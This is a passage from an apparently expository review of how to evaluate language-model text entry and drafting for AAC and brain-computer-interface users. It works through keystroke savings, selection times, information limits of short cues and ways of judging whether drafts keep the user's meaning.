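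His first list of suggestions contained the sentence he wanted in 14 of 18 scripted cases and six of nine unscripted ones. Replacing a single word succeeded less often, in 58% of attempts on scripted dialogues and 21% on unscripted ones. The simulation had predicted 71% for scripted text, so he sometimes overlooked the right word.

The second participant typed 27 phrases with SpeakFaster over six days, in unscripted test conversations with an experimenter. He averaged 10.4 words a minute, 29% faster than his everyday average of 8.1. That everyday average is a weaker baseline than the first participant's.

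The two baselines also differ in whether the keyboard had adapted to the person's vocabulary. Cai and colleagues cleared the first participant's word prediction history before the experiment so that it would not affect the results, but left the second participant's alone. Clearing the history makes the test more controlled but gives the user a worse keyboard than he has at home, so it probably overstates what he would gain by switching.

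The first participant's results also show why an evaluator should calculate savings from total selections and total characters. He saved 36.0% of keystrokes on scripted dialogues with SpeakFaster, which means he made 0.64 selections per character. At his speed of 6.54 words, or 32.7 characters, a minute, that would be 21 selections a minute, one every 2.9 seconds. But he needed at least 3.5 seconds for each key press, and longer to choose a sentence. The figures probably conflict because Cai and colleagues averaged the savings sentence by sentence, which gives a short sentence full of corrections as much weight as a long one.

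Suppose a user enters a 40-character sentence with 12 selections, saving 70%, and a 5-character sentence with 10 selections, saving −100%. The two savings average −15%, but the user made 22 selections for 45 characters in total, so the saving that describes their effort is 51%.

### The time it takes to choose a sentence

The first gaze typist needed 3.5 to 5 seconds for each key press. Choosing one of SpeakFaster's suggested sentences took him 12.7 seconds on average in scripted dialogues and 21.2 seconds in unscripted ones, and choosing a replacement word took 5 to 7 seconds. He waited less than one second for the language model, so a faster model would have saved him little time.

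Typing at 4.05 words a minute takes 14.8 seconds a word. With SpeakFaster he needed 9.2 seconds a word, about 4 for typing and 5.2 for the extra work of using the system, such as reading suggestions and opening the spelling mode. It therefore saved him nearly 11 seconds of typing a word but added 5.2 seconds of other work.

For the phone typists, SpeakFaster cut typing time by 1.4 seconds a word but added 1.7 seconds of extra work. This implies a small loss of speed, yet their average speed on the same scripted dialogues rose by 13%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Averaging speeds across people can give a different result from averaging times across words, which is another reason to publish totals.

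The table below applies the gaze typist's times to the jacket sentence, with 4 seconds for each key press or button. Choosing a sentence takes him 13 seconds when copying and 21 when composing. All counts include the press that makes the device speak, so typing every letter takes 39 selections and 156 seconds. The table assumes that rejecting all the suggestions takes him as long as choosing one, and that picking a word from an ordinary prediction list takes no longer than pressing a key. The second assumption favors the word list.

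| Route | Selections | Savings | Time when copying | Time when composing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word prediction | 18 | 54% | 72 s | 72 s |
| Initials, with the right sentence on the first list | 8 | 79% | 41 s | 49 s |
| Initials, then one replaced word | 11 | 72% | 56 s | 62 s |
| Initials, then three letters of one word | 13 | 67% | 74 s | 90 s |

All three SpeakFaster routes save more keystrokes than word prediction, but spelling out part of a word makes the user slower. When he composes his own sentences, SpeakFaster is faster on average only if the first list is right often enough to make up for the time lost when it is wrong. If every failure led to the last route, the first list would have to be right at least 44% of the time. It was right for six of his nine unscripted sentences, so SpeakFaster would still be slightly faster for him.

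Predicting whole sentences helps less when the sentences are short. Typing "No thanks" letter by letter takes 10 selections, including the speak key, or 40 seconds. Typing the initials *nt* and choosing the sentence from a list takes 21 seconds when copying, but a word list that offered each word after its first letter would need five selections, or 20 seconds. Longer sentences have more keystrokes to save, but the model is less likely to guess them, and they take longer to read. The phone typists needed about two seconds to choose a phrase of one or two words and more than four seconds for a phrase of eight or more.

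The same reasoning applies to sentence retrieval. If savings of 96% translated directly into speed, the user would be 25 times as fast as someone typing every letter. But if this gaze typist pressed 1.5 keys and then took 13 seconds to choose a sentence, he would need 19 seconds for the jacket sentence instead of 156, which is about eight times as fast.

An evaluator should record which route the user takes for each sentence, how long each step lasts and whether the user gives up. Frisch and colleagues also recommend noting when users accept a close-enough prediction and when they correct it. Someone who speaks the sentence with "black" in it has saved three selections but may get the wrong jacket. In a test with a target text, an evaluator should report the word error rate next to the savings, because it measures such errors.

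### Systems since SpeakFaster

Researchers have since tried newer language models, though few have tested them with AAC users. Google's *日本社会の進歩に貢献する AI を目指して* (2025) describes Project VOICE, which uses Gemini to predict what a person with a speech or motor impairment wants to say. Google has released the software as free, open-source code, so evaluators can test it without building their own system.

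*MindChat* (2025) describes a brain-controlled keyboard that suggests words and sentences using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An average message took 13.39 selections, compared with 35.91 for simulated letter-by-letter typing with the same error rate as the participants' equipment. That is 63% fewer selections, but the message took only 33% less time (98 seconds instead of 146) because each selection took 7.3 seconds instead of 4.1. By the break-even rule, the system would have remained faster as long as each selection took less than 10.9 seconds.

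Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the first letter of each word in a sentence, but spelled out ten common words, such as "the" and "you". If a keyboard gave each of these words its own key, entering the whole word would take one selection, the same as its initial, and would give the model more information. The input can still be ambiguous. For example, "The b is r h" might mean "The bus is right here" or "The bed is really hard".

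The model chose better sentences when Lacosse and colleagues added information about the scene, the speaker's emotion and the reason for speaking. With this context, its five suggestions included an acceptable sentence up to 88% of the time on scenes and sentences generated by AI. On opening remarks that online workers had written about photographs, it reached 73%, about twice the figure without context.

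These scores are not comparable with SpeakFaster's, which predicted about two thirds of sentences from initials alone in simulation, because SpeakFaster's suggestions had to match the target exactly. Lacosse and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether each suggestion had the same meaning, sentiment and intent as the target, so a suggestion could pass with different words.

The generated scenes also gave Gemini unusually good clues. Another language model had written each sentence to fit a particular object, emotion and purpose, and Gemini then received those same details. When Lacosse and colleagues withheld the emotion, the purpose and how explicitly the speaker expressed themselves, accuracy fell by 17 points. A real device would have to infer these details from a camera, a microphone or the user's behaviour, and would sometimes be wrong.

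Lacosse and colleagues did not test the system with users or measure how long people would take to read its suggestions. The 88% success rate also does not include the keystrokes needed to correct the other 12% of sentences, since their simulation had no equivalent of SpeakFaster's spelling and replacement steps. To calculate keystroke savings, an evaluator would have to add those steps and decide whether a sentence with the right meaning but the wrong words needs correcting.

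## Measuring savings when the system writes from a brief cue

SpeakFaster's suggestions could be compared with a sentence the user already had in mind, even when the model failed to predict it. When an assistant composes a draft from a cue, there is no written text for the draft to match, so the savings formula has no baseline. The software can easily measure the draft's own length, but using that as the baseline raises the score with every sentence the assistant adds.

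### One email, four percentages

Suppose a user wants to send a colleague this 96-character message: "I'll be late this Friday, so please ask Sam to leave the keys with Marina at the reception desk." They enter the cue *late friday ask sam keys*, which takes 24 keys. The assistant returns a 480-character email with a greeting, an apology, the request, an offer to call and a sign-off, but it asks Sam to leave the keys "somewhere safe". Selecting those words and typing *with marina at reception* in their place takes 30 keys. We count the repaired email as still 480 characters long and leave out the key that sends it, which every method needs.

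| What the evaluator compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cue alone, with typing the draft | 1 − 24/480 | 95% saved |
| Cue and repair, with typing the draft | 1 − 54/480 | 89% saved |
| Cue and repair, with typing the user's own message | 1 − 54/96 | 44% saved |
| Cue and repair, with entering the user's own message by word prediction (48 keys) | 1 − 54/48 | 12.5% more selections |

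The 95% leaves out the work of correcting the draft, so it applies only to drafts that the user accepts unchanged. The 89% is the right figure for someone who needed an email of this length, such as a formal complaint to a landlord that has to cover several points. The user in this example would never have typed 480 characters. For them, the 44% measures how much typing the assistant saved in getting their own message across. It is also the figure to compare with older results for word prediction, which use the same baseline of letter-by-letter typing.

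The user already has word prediction, so none of these three figures shows whether they should use the assistant. With word prediction, their message takes 48 keys, and drafting took six more selections than that. A therapist choosing equipment for this person needs the last row. It also gives a limit for repair, since drafting reduces this user's selections only if fixing the draft takes fewer than 48 − 24 = 24 keys. The user may still prefer the email because it is more polite than the message they would have typed. An evaluator should record this as a good reason to draft, but not as a saving.

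The assistant's settings can change the result too. With the same cue and repair, the saving measured against the draft would be 78% for a 240-character email and 94% for a 960-character one. A developer could raise this score by telling the model to write more, but the user would then have more text to read and check for mistakes. Measured against the user's own message, the saving is 44% however long the email is.

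Entry rate is misleading in the same way. At four seconds a key, the cue and repair take 216 seconds. Counting all 96 words of the email gives 27 words a minute, more than twice the average for people with physical impairments who use an ordinary keyboard. Counting only the user's own message gives 5.3 words a minute, compared with 6.0 for word prediction, and including the time it takes to read the email would lower the rate further.

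Finding out what the user's own message would have been is a separate problem. An evaluator who has that message should publish all five counts (24, 30, 48, 96 and 480 in this example) so that readers can calculate the comparison they need.

### When no suggestion can be wrong

An experiment with a brain-controlled keyboard shows how much a savings score can change when there is no target text. Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh describe the system, a forerunner of Rutgers's ChatBCI-Assist, in *ChatBCI* (2024). The rows and columns of an on-screen keyboard flash in turn, and electrodes on the scalp detect the brain's response when the key the user wants lights up. Each selection took more than half a minute. After every selection, GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI, suggested ten words.

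Seven volunteers without disabilities each made up a sentence about a picture and copied it, first with the suggestions and then letter by letter. Hong and colleagues report average savings of 53%, counting only the selections that brought the text closer to the target, not mistakes or corrections. Counting every selection, the volunteers made 117 to enter 181 characters, a saving of 35% over flawless letter-by-letter typing. But nobody types flawlessly on this equipment, and the same sentences took 306 selections letter by letter, so the suggestions cut the number of selections by 62%. The letter-by-letter session always came second, when people were probably more tired. For "I want some water", the published saving is 35%, but the volunteer needed 25 selections with suggestions and 23 without them.

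In another task, Hong and colleagues asked the volunteers to improvise a meaningful sentence beginning with H, using as many suggested words as they could. Average savings rose to 81%, and speed from 2.8 to 8.5 characters a minute. The sentence with the highest saving, 86%, has 104 characters and begins "home decor magazine subscription trends design ideas". The lowest saving, 72%, was for "hope is never lost".

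Hong and colleagues defend improvising as closer to everyday communication, where different words can serve the same purpose. That is a fair point about wording, but these volunteers had nothing in particular to say, so any word they picked became part of the target. Their savings fell 30% short of the theoretical limit for word prediction when they copied text, but only 2% short when they improvised. With a fixed target, a gap that small would mean that the predictions were nearly perfect, but here it means that people accepted the words they were offered. If the experimenters had given them something to convey, such as the time and place of an appointment, they could still have chosen their own words, and a fluent sentence could have conveyed the wrong information.

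### KWickChat

In *KWickChat* (2022), Shen, Yang and colleagues had a target text and used it to judge their system's replies, but not to count the savings. KWickChat is the keyword system that Cai and colleagues contrasted with SpeakFaster. The user enters a few keywords, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, composes several full replies from three kinds of input:

- the keywords
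- up to three previous exchanges in the conversation
- a persona, which is a short list of facts about the user, such as "i like to go hunting"

Shen and colleagues trained it on about 11,000 conversations between online workers, who each played an assigned character while getting to know a stranger. For each reply, another language model, BERT, picked out the words closest in meaning to the whole reply, and GPT-2 learned to rebuild the reply from them.

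They tested the system with a simulated user:

1. BERT picks keywords from a reply that an online worker really wrote.
2. The simulated user types the keywords one at a time. With word prediction switched on, each keystroke has a 60% chance of completing the word.
3. After each keyword, GPT-2 composes several replies.
4. If one of them has a word error rate of 0.65 or less compared with the real reply, the program stops. It divides the keys typed so far by the keys needed to type the generated reply, and subtracts the result from 1.
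5. If the keywords run out first, the program records a saving of 0%.

The average saving with word prediction was about 71%. (The paper's conclusion gives 77% for the same threshold, without explaining the difference.)

A word error rate of 0.65 allows 13 errors in a 20-word reply. Shen and colleagues chose that threshold because the system's average error rate levelled off there, however many keywords it was given. The threshold therefore reflects the system's performance, and nobody had asked users what error rate they would accept. When there were many keywords, the keyword list alone came close to the same error rate without a model.

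Word error rate is also a poor test of whether a reply says the right thing. Suppose the user means "i have a bow" and the system offers "i do not have a bow". The reply reverses the meaning but passes, because two extra words against a target of four give an error rate of 50%. In one of the paper's examples, the real reply is "i've a bird and she loves cheeseburgers like me, my favorite". KWickChat produced "i have a bird that loves cheeseburgers, i also like them", which has a similar meaning but fails with an error rate of 75%.

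The threshold does limit how far a long reply can inflate the savings. A generated reply that matches a ten-word target can have at most six extra words. At five characters a word, typing 15 keys saves 70% of the keystrokes for a ten-word reply and 81% for a sixteen-word one, a much smaller distortion than in the email example. Shen and colleagues could have avoided even this distortion by dividing by the length of the real reply, which they had.

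Recording failures as 0% also overstates savings. If a user types 20 keystrokes of keywords and the system doesn't produce a usable 50-character reply, the user still has to type the reply, for a total of 70 keystrokes and a saving of −40%.

Shen and colleagues also had two volunteers read 25 conversations with four exchanges each. For each exchange, the volunteers rated four generated replies from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) for how well they matched the meaning of the real one. The median rating for the best reply in each set of four was 4 for both judges, who agreed closely with each other. Many of the 400 replies scored 1, but few exchanges had only replies that scored 1. This is stronger evidence than the 71%, because the judges compared meanings. Applying it to real users still means assuming that they read all four replies, find the best one, and choose keywords as well as a program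 that has already seen the finished sentence.

In one of the published conversations, the user's persona likes remodelling homes, hunting and shooting a bow. The other person mentions canning and whittling as hobbies, and the user enters *remodel bow hunting*. All four replies mention remodelling, but two leave out bows and hunting, and the other two deny owning a bow. One of these reads "i remodel homes but i do not have a bow and huntingbow". Entering the keywords and choosing a reply takes 20 selections, and the sentence has 55 characters. Sending it would therefore count as a 64% saving when measured against the draft, even though it doesn't fit the persona.

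Current models are far better than GPT-2 and would rarely contradict a persona so plainly. They would still have to guess whether the user wanted to say that they hunt with the bow, that they are selling it, or that they would like to go hunting at the weekend. Shen and colleagues do not claim that the replies suit real users. They present the simulation as a step towards testing with AAC users, and warn that such a system could put "words into people's mouths".

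### How much 24 keys can specify

The information in a cue limits how much of a draft the user can have determined. The cue in the email example is 24 keys long, and each key is one of 27 symbols, the letters and the space. Choosing one of 27 equally likely symbols takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, so the cue carries at most about 114 bits. This means there are about 2¹¹⁴ possible cues of that length, and with the same background information and settings, an assistant can't produce more different drafts than that.

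There are far more possible emails than that. Most estimates of the information needed to identify each character of English, given the text before it, are around one bit. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character when they could see the previous 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four language models instead of people. On web pages, the models' estimates were within Shannon's range at 100 characters of context, and decreased slowly as the context grew to 10,000. The best model in Gaines and Vertanen's simulations needed 1.08 bits per character on everyday messages.

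At one bit per character, singling out one 480-character email takes about 480 bits. The cue supplies at most 114, so at least 366 must come from elsewhere. The table applies the same arithmetic to other ways of entering text.

| Text to single out | Bits needed | What the user enters | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket sentence, 38 characters | 38 | 7 initials | 33 bits |
| Own message, 96 characters | 96 | 48 selections from 27 keys and 5 listed words | 240 bits |
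| Own message, 96 characters | 96 | 24-key cue | 114 bits |
| Draft, 480 characters | 480 | 24-key cue | 114 bits |
| Draft, 480 characters | 480 | Cue and 30 keys of repair | 257 bits |

A sentence's initials carry almost enough information to identify it, and the preceding conversation can supply the rest. Consistent with this, SpeakFaster's model recovered about twice as many sentences from initials when it also had the conversation. Without that information, initials can be ambiguous, as in Lacosse and colleagues' example of *hwtgoap*, which could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception".

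The 24-key cue does not carry enough information to identify the user's own message. The 114-bit figure, which would be enough, assumes that all 27 symbols are equally likely at every position. Real words use letters unevenly, and after *frida* the next letter is almost certain. If the cue carries two bits per character, it supplies 48 bits, half of what the message needs. The missing half includes Marina and the reception desk, which no model could have worked out from *late friday ask sam keys*.

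One bit per character is also an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Across Shannon's range, the email needs between 290 and 620 bits, and the cue could specify it only if English took less than 0.24 bits per character. Text from a language model is probably more predictable than text people write, which would lower the number of bits per character. The opening words of a message raise it, because they are harder to predict with little text before them.

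A more serious objection is that the user did not need that exact email. If 2⁴⁰⁰ different emails would have served equally well, arriving at any one of them takes only 80 bits, which the cue might supply. Nobody knows how to count the acceptable emails, so we cannot conclude from the arithmetic that a draft misses the user's meaning, only that the user did not choose most of the wording. The user can still make the wording theirs by reading the draft and approving it. With word prediction they approve one word at a time, usually a word they were about to type, whereas with a draft they approve around 90 words at once, including claims they had not thought of making.

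### Where the rest can come from

The missing information can come from the conversation, from text the user has stored, or from the model's predictions of what people usually write. The source matters because the first two can be specific to this user and occasion, while the third reflects people in general.

In an example from KWickChat, a user whose persona mentions rap music and a pet called Charlie entered *philip charlie listening music*. One of the replies introduced the speaker as Philip and added "i am listening to rap music right now with my pet charlie". The system could properly add "rap" and "pet" because the user had supplied those facts earlier. But "right now" was in neither the keywords nor the persona, and might have been false.

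Stored text could have fixed the email in the same way. If the user had once written "leave anything for me with Marina at reception", the assistant could have put that in the draft, and the user would still have decided what the draft said, though on an earlier day. With nothing to repair, the user would have made 24 selections, half as many as with word prediction and 75% fewer than letter by letter.

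Stored text requires extra selections if the user typed it specifically for the system, as with a persona, but not if it comes from messages they would have sent anyway. The four facts in the bow hunter's persona total 103 characters, including spaces, which adds about one selection per message over the first hundred messages. An evaluator should count these extra selections, particularly in short trials.

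Weinberg and colleagues show that even a large collection of personal text can misrepresent its writer. The lead author logged 19,764 messages in seven months, averaging 8.5 words, or about 168,000 words. The team split each message after its first word, then after its second, and so on, and trained the model to supply the rest each time. But within two weeks the lead author had begun to censor himself, because he did not want the model to learn certain jokes and swear words. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour without leaving a record. Software then removed another 269 messages as potentially offensive. The training messages were therefore politer than what he would normally write, so the model's drafts may be well informed about his life and still not say what he would have said.

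The system can also draw on the conversation. In *MindChat*'s simulations, which used fixed target texts and no input errors, GPT-4o saved an average of 55% of selections in single-turn dialogues and 64% in longer ones, where it could read the earlier turns. The dialogues also differed in other ways, so the history may not account for the whole gain. Frisch and colleagues list further possibilities, such as listening to the conversation around the user, using a camera, identifying the conversation partner and asking that partner for suggestions. They note that nobody has established whether AAC users, or the people around them, would want this kind of monitoring.

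An evaluator can find out where the content of a draft came from by running the same cue with and without the stored text and the conversation, several times each because a model's answers can vary. Facts that appear only when the stored text is available probably came from it. The evaluator can then mark each statement in the final draft that has no basis in the cue, the conversation or the stored text. In the email, these would be the apology and the offer to call. The offer to call matters most because a person who cannot speak clearly might never have made it.

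### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems draw on more personal information than KWickChat's handful of facts. *SocializeChat* (2025) describes an AAC tool for older adults with speech impairments that uses a GPT model to suggest sentences from the user's stored memories, taking into account the topics they like and how close they are to the other person. Its designers worried that people with motor impairments would tire if they had to keep changing generated sentences in the middle of a conversation. The natural test of such a tool is therefore how many selections users make to correct its suggestions, which a saving measured against the length of the suggestions would not show.

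Other systems expand the request before writing. In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026), Peng tested a tool that turns a one-sentence request to a chatbot into a brief with eight parts: what the user wants, why, for whom, when, where, how to do it, how much, and in what tone. The user writes the first part and the software fills in the other seven. Fifty people tried it on tasks they chose. They needed an average of 1.62 rounds of exchange with the chatbot, compared with 4.05 for a simple request, and their satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 4.04 out of 5. Most participants (82%) changed no more than two parts of the brief. Peng's employer supplies the tool, and the study covered general chatbot use, not AAC.

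Showing the brief first can save a slow typist work. Someone who wants a travel guide can change "for families" to "for wheelchair users" in one line of the brief instead of correcting it throughout 2,000 words. But the number of rounds is a poor measure of effort for this group, because a round can be any length. Four rounds of ten keys take 40 selections, while one round of 30 keys plus two 15-key rewrites of parts of the brief takes 60.

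Peng also had a language model score 3,240 chatbot answers from 1 to 5 for how well they met the user's likely intent. Answers to the AI-expanded briefs averaged 4.93. This rating has the same baseline problem as a savings percentage. The scoring model was given only the original one-sentence task and the answer, so its scores could not reflect whether the seven added parts were what anyone wanted. If the software had specified the wrong audience, a good answer for that audience could still have scored 5.

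People with speech implants need drafting less than gaze typists do, because they can enter text much faster. Casey Harrell averages 56 words a minute with his implant, so a 480-character email would take him less than two minutes. One of SpeakFaster's gaze typists, at 8.1 words a minute, would need about twelve. Harrell is trying to say particular words, so the system has a definite sequence to get right.

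But implants also have no target text to be checked against once people use them for real conversation. Paradromics, an American company, announced in September 2026 that the first person to receive its implant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used it for speech and text in real time. She had moved on from copying sentences that researchers chose to answering open-ended questions, and she talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Only she knew what she was about to say, so the only way to check the system's words is to find out from her what she meant.

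## Deciding what the user meant

An evaluator who asks whether a draft says what the user meant could be asking about any of four things:

- wording: the exact words the user would have chosen
- meaning: the claims, requests and details in the message, however they are phrased
- purpose: what the message is supposed to bring about
- a delegated choice: something the user knowingly left to the system, such as how to open the message

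Suppose the user owns a blue jacket and a black one and wants to ask a friend, "Can you bring my blue jacket tomorrow?" The table shows four possible outcomes.

| What the friend receives | Word error rate | Same wording | Same meaning | Purpose met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you bring my blue jacket tomorrow?", sent after the friend has left home | 0% | yes | yes | no |
| "Could you bring me my blue jacket tomorrow, please?" | 43% | no | yes | yes |
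| "I'm always cold here. Can you bring my blue jacket tomorrow?" | 57% | no | no | yes |
| "Can you bring my black jacket tomorrow?" | 14% | no | no | no |

Word error rate is misleading for these messages, as it was for KWickChat's replies. The request for the wrong jacket scores better than both drafts that would have brought the right one. Evaluators can score wording and meaning separately, as Cave (2024) did in *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition*, a study of automatic captions for three people with ALS.

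In the third row, the draft adds a claim about being cold. If the user had asked the system to give a reason, choosing one would have been the system's job, though the user would presumably want a true one. Otherwise, the system made the claim up. Before the draft appears, the evaluator needs to find out what the user is delegating, because someone who has just read a harmless extra sentence may say they don't mind it even if they didn't ask for it.

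Some users decide in advance what they will never leave to the model. For their autoethnography, a study of the lead author's own experience, Weinberg and colleagues kept swearing and dark humour out of the training messages, partly because the lead author did not trust the model to use them at the right moment.

### Which level an occasion calls for

Exact wording matters for names, passwords and doses, and for jokes that depend on a single word. When someone describes symptoms to a doctor, a paraphrase is fine as long as it doesn't lose or add a symptom. When someone orders a coffee, any sentence that gets them the right one will do. Many people would happily let the system write the closing line of a routine email.

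Some parts of a message may need to be more exact than others. In "Hello, please could I have more baclofen, 10 mg, before Friday?", the name of the medicine and the dose have to be exact, the deadline can be worded in any way, and the greeting hardly matters. An evaluator can ask the user which parts must stay as they are, then score those parts for wording and the rest for meaning.

Sometimes the user has no settled intention to compare with the draft. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, point out that children learning language through a communication aid may not yet know what they think, and need time and conversation to work it out. A system that turns their two words into an adult sentence may take that opportunity away. Adults also work out what to say as they go. In the autoethnography, the lead author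 was describing a study when the model suggested "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He had not planned to say this, but he accepted it because it was accurate and helpful.

Scoring that message against his original plan would count the phrase as an error, while scoring it by his reaction would count it as a success. An evaluator can record both the plan and the reaction by asking the user for the main point before the system suggests anything, then asking afterwards whether they are glad of what it added. Weinberg and colleagues make a similar distinction between planned and exploratory writing. A slightly different suggestion may distract someone who already knows what they want to say but may help someone who is still deciding.

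### Accepting a draft when rewriting is slow

A user's acceptance of a draft is weak evidence that the draft was right, though it is easy for software to log. If correcting a flaw takes 20 selections at five seconds each, accepting the draft shows only that the user didn't think the correction was worth 100 seconds.

A phone typist who needs half a second per key could make the same correction in ten seconds. If the flaw bothers both people as much as a 30-second delay would, the phone typist corrects it and the slower typist sends the draft unchanged. An evaluator who compared their acceptance rates would wrongly conclude that the drafts suited the slower typist better.

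Corrections are even less practical during conversation. According to *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’*, a pause of more than three seconds is awkward, so few people will spend 100 seconds fixing a detail while someone waits.

The editing tools also affect the acceptance rate. SpeakFaster's users could replace a wrong word with three selections, which would take 15 seconds at the same pace. Accepting a sentence with a wrong word is therefore better evidence of the user's view of it than accepting a draft that takes 100 seconds to fix. If a developer makes editing easier, the acceptance rate may fall even though the messages improve, because users now correct flaws they used to tolerate.

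People may also accept a draft because they missed the flaw, or because the alternative was to say nothing. *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 20 disabled people, many of whom kept using generative AI out of necessity although they were sceptical of it. Only one participant used AAC, but AAC users often have fewer alternatives, so their continued use is probably no better a sign of approval.

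One remedy is for the evaluator to show the user each message they sent after the conversation and ask whether they would have changed anything if someone else had done the typing. Suppose a user accepted 45 of 50 drafts unchanged, and later said they would have changed 15 of those. The acceptance rate is 90%, but only 60% of the drafts were what the user wanted. A yes-or-no answer takes one selection, and the user only needs to explain the changes that matter.

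Low acceptance is hard to interpret too. The autoethnography's lead author accepted a suggestion in 153 of the 6,564 messages he wrote over three months, or 2.3%. Suggestions appeared after nearly every word whether or not he wanted help, so ignoring one did not mean it was bad. He also typed about 31 words a minute without suggestions. At that speed, the suggestions he accepted, which averaged 7.5 words, would have taken him about 14 seconds each to type. SpeakFaster's second gaze typist, at 8.1 words a minute, would have needed about 56 seconds and so would have had much more reason to accept them.

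In 114 of the 153 cases, he took every word the model offered. Weinberg and colleagues see this as a sign that the model's output closely matched what he meant. It is some evidence of that, because he could stop at any word and reject a suggestion with little effort. But the figure leaves out the suggestions he ignored, so it shows only that the ones he used usually fitted.

### What AAC users keep and what they hand over

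In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried live suggestions from a large language model. The prototype could extend a short reply, answer a question about the user's life or turn a few words into a request for help. Participants believed it could save them time and effort, but they wanted the phrases to reflect their own style.

A small expansion can change the user's meaning. In one of the prototype's examples, someone asked how things were going, the user typed "OK", and the suggestions included "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks". The second would be wrong if the user chose "OK" because they were having a mediocre day. According to the University of Maryland's *Valencia explores how large language models can accommodate people with disabilities*, participants also found that some suggestions were too formal and showed less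 of their personality. Valencia says that AAC users take pride in writing their own words because this is how they show other people who they are.

The most direct way to keep a user's style is to offer them their own sentences. In *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’*, Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson discuss Waller's experience with GenieTalk, which suggests whole sentences only if the user has typed them before. Waller studies AAC and sometimes uses it herself, because other people can't always understand her speech. When she once lost her voice for three days, she wrote in a notebook and soon found she could turn back and point to things she had already written. With GenieTalk, she felt for the first time that she was communicating "with my voice, not with someone else's text". She also recalls another AAC user who wanted to keep his unusual sentence structure, which a model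 trained on other people's writing would tend to correct.

Waller helped design GenieTalk and has used it only intermittently since 2019, so her account shows what reusing one's own words can offer but not how many people would benefit. Reused sentences can also not fit the occasion, like the stored jacket request that ended in "tonight", so an evaluator still needs to check the meaning.

A model trained on someone's messages can imitate their style in new content. In the autoethnography, the model switched between English and Argentine Spanish much as the lead author does. It once supplied "doradito", the word he would have used for a well-done pizza crust, although the word was not in its training data. On average, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice 3.94 out of 5 and the helpfulness of its suggestions 3.61.

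The diary shows how much these averages depended on the situation. During one meeting at a technology company's research lab, he accepted nine suggestions in full, adding 74 words. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which added five words. At an airport, late for a flight, he rejected all 130. The team had instructed the model not to introduce new ideas, but he noticed over time that it was steering conversations towards familiar topics and vocabulary.

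Some suggestions were accurate but unwelcome. When he began telling his family history, the model filled in details that he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months of messages. He was impressed but also found it invasive. Those suggestions would have scored perfectly on factual accuracy, so an evaluator should also ask whether the user wanted to say something to the person they were addressing.

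Other users are glad to leave more of the wording to AI. Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Serious?*, studied five AAC users making humorous comments and found that they were willing to give up some control over the words to get a joke in on time. In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn’t Wait*, an AAC user responds to the worry that AI makes people sound less like themselves. The writer says that building every sentence letter by letter while everyone else joked "wasn't the authentic me", because timing is a large part of many people's personality. By that standard, an AI-drafted joke that arrives on time is more faithful to its author than one in the author's exact words that arrives two minutes late.

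These accounts are consistent with those of Valencia's participants, who valued both the effort saved and their own style. The same person may want exact wording in an argument and speed in a joke. If an evaluator asks only whether a user prefers control or speed overall, the answer will depend on which occasion the user had in mind.

People who may one day need a brain-computer interface face a similar choice. Klein, Kinsella and colleagues, in *Ethical issues raised by incorporating personalized language models*, interviewed 15 people with neurodegenerative diseases and collected written answers from 51 about adding personalized language models to these devices. Interviews like these can identify concerns before a device exists, but the participants had diseases that could take away their speech and movement, so many were presumably imagining a need they did not yet have. The AAC users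 making jokes show how preferences can change when someone is waiting for a reply.

With a speech implant, the language model also helps work out which words the person tried to say, so it can replace an unlikely word with a more common one before the user has a draft to approve. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* reports the argument that such models add to users' control, because decoding without them is still too inaccurate for people to get their message across reliably. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* accepts that the models are necessary for now and suggests letting users choose how much weight to give them. An evaluator could test several settings with common and unusual sentences, since a heavier weight will probably improve accuracy on common sentences and reduce it on unusual ones.

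### Four measures and their weaknesses

Frisch and colleagues propose measuring accuracy in several ways, because whether a message is right depends on the person and the occasion. These include comparing meaning automatically, asking users for their own judgement, measuring success at a task and reviewing logs later. Each method can miss something that another would catch.

Automatic comparison scores how close a draft comes to a written reference, such as the user's own message. One method uses embeddings, which represent each sentence as a list of numbers so that sentences used in similar ways get similar lists. Embeddings handle paraphrase much better than word error rate does. But people talk about blue jackets and black jackets in much the same way, so requests for the two are likely to get similar lists, and a draft that asks for the wrong color can still score high.

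Another method is to have a language model judge whether the draft keeps the user's meaning. Current models can detect that a draft mentions a blue jacket instead of a black one if they are told which one the user meant. A judge given only the cue *jacket tomorrow* lacks this information, just as the model that scored Peng's expanded briefs had no information about whether the added parts were wanted. The judge may also share the drafting model's assumptions, particularly if both are versions of the same model. If the drafting model adds an apology to a message about being late, the judge may not flag it.

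The evaluator should check the judge against users' own verdicts on a sample of drafts, measuring the share of faulty drafts it catches and the share of sound drafts it wrongly flags. Overall agreement is not a reliable measure because it can be high even when the judge misses most errors. Suppose users find a wrong fact in 20 of 200 drafts, and the judge flags 8 of those 20 and 4 of the 180 sound drafts. It catches 40% of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It agrees with users on 92% of all drafts, but a judge that approved every draft would agree with them on 90%.

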